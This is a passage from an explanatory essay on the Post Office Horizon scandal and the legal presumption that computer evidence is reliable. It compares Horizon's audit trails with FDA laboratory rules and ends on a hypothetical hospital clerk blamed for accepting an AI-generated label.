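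Williams recommended that claimants receive what a civil court would award them. The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) sets out this recommendation and the government's replies to the others.

The inquiry has not yet published its account of who was responsible. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, said in July that the remaining five volumes would be published together, but not for some months, partly because the people and organisations he criticises must have a chance to respond. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reports that the police were waiting for those volumes before recommending charges. A BBC headline of 1 December 2026, listed in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, puts the number of suspects at 15.

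Capture, a system that some branches used before Horizon, now raises the same questions. It ran on separate computers, and its software and floppy disks had faults. In October the government announced an investigation into the software used before Horizon, and by mid-November three Capture convictions had gone to the Court of Appeal. Investigators may find less evidence than they did for Horizon. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish, who helped to expose the problem, states that the Post Office first said it had no information about Capture.

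### Reform of computer evidence

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, which asked for views on the presumption. The justice minister, Sarah Sackman, warned in the ministry's announcement that "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence could have a devastating effect on people's lives.

A year later, peers proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have removed the presumption. Prosecutors would have had to reasonably demonstrate that the relevant hardware and software were reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate on 11 February 2026. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, argued in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) that AI and deepfakes made the change more urgent.

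The main argument against removing the presumption is that trials could take much longer if the prosecution had to prove that every device worked. Computers produce some of the evidence in almost every criminal case, including phone records, emails and card payments. Defendants could also raise technical objections to evidence that nobody seriously doubts.

By the debate on 10 March, the government was planning a narrower change through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. One peer complained that this would keep the "absurdity" of presuming that computer evidence is reliable. Baroness Kidron asked how someone accused because of a glitch could prove the glitch without proper access to the system. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports a more hopeful statement from another minister,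 Lord Stockwood, who said work was under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion".

Kidron's question is more important than the wording of the presumption. Even if prosecutors had been required to show that Horizon was generally reliable, they could probably have done so, because it processed millions of transactions correctly. A sub-postmaster needed to know about the rare faults that could explain a particular shortfall. The proposals IALS published in 2020 would have helped, because they called for early disclosure of known errors and of records showing how an organisation managed its system.

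AI makes the presumption even less useful. A conventional accounting program that records one payment four times is faulty, but a language model can run exactly as its developer intended and still mark an urgent letter as routine. Proof that the computer was working properly would therefore not show that the label was right. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* similarly calls both section 69 and the presumption outdated, because police and courts now use systems whose outputs are only probable.

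### Why the trails led to different causes

| Question | Drug laboratory under FDA rules | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change a record? | Authorised staff, with administrators separate from the people responsible for results | Branch staff, and Fujitsu staff from a distance |
| Does the change show? | Yes, with the old value, unless someone disables or alters the trail | Sub-postmasters couldn't see Fujitsu's changes |
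| Who checks? | A reviewer at the company, then FDA inspectors | The Post Office and Fujitsu |
| Who may challenge it? | The FDA, which can demand the original data | Sub-postmasters, but usually without the data they needed |

When the Post Office's auditors visited a branch, they counted the cash and compared it with Horizon's figure. This check could show that the two figures differed, but not why. The difference could come from any of three sources:

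shortfall = theft + mistakes by staff + errors in Horizon

Nobody can work out the three parts from the total alone. The Post Office generally treated the third as zero, so it blamed any shortfall on the people in the branch. In the laboratory example, the reviewer could compare the typed weight with the balance's printout and find the step where the error began. Horizon's users needed similar evidence, such as a cash delivery record or a report from an engineer who had seen the same fault elsewhere.

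The two systems also differ in who suffers when evidence is missing. Under US law, the FDA can treat a drug as adulterated if the company didn't follow good manufacturing practice, even if nothing is wrong with the tablets. A company that can't produce its test data therefore risks action against it. When Horizon data was missing, the sub-postmaster suffered, because the shortfall still counted against them and the defence had no data to rebut it with.

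The checkers had different financial incentives to investigate. The Post Office could recover a shortfall by blaming the sub-postmaster, but if it blamed Horizon, it would have had to bear the loss and might have had to reopen old cases. FDA inspectors gain nothing by accepting a false result. Able's quality staff were in a position more like the Post Office's, and they also failed to check the audit trails. This suggests that the checker's independence and access to the original data mattered more than the design of the log.

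The hospital booking clerk could end up in the same position as a sub-postmaster. The log shows that the clerk accepted the label "routine" at 11:40 without opening the letter, but the vendor controls both the log and the list of known faults. Before disciplining the clerk, the hospital should ask the vendor whether anyone there could have written or changed that entry, and whether other hospitals have reported the same fault. The clerk should also see the answers and the original data, because blaming the clerk would be convenient for both the hospital and the vendor.
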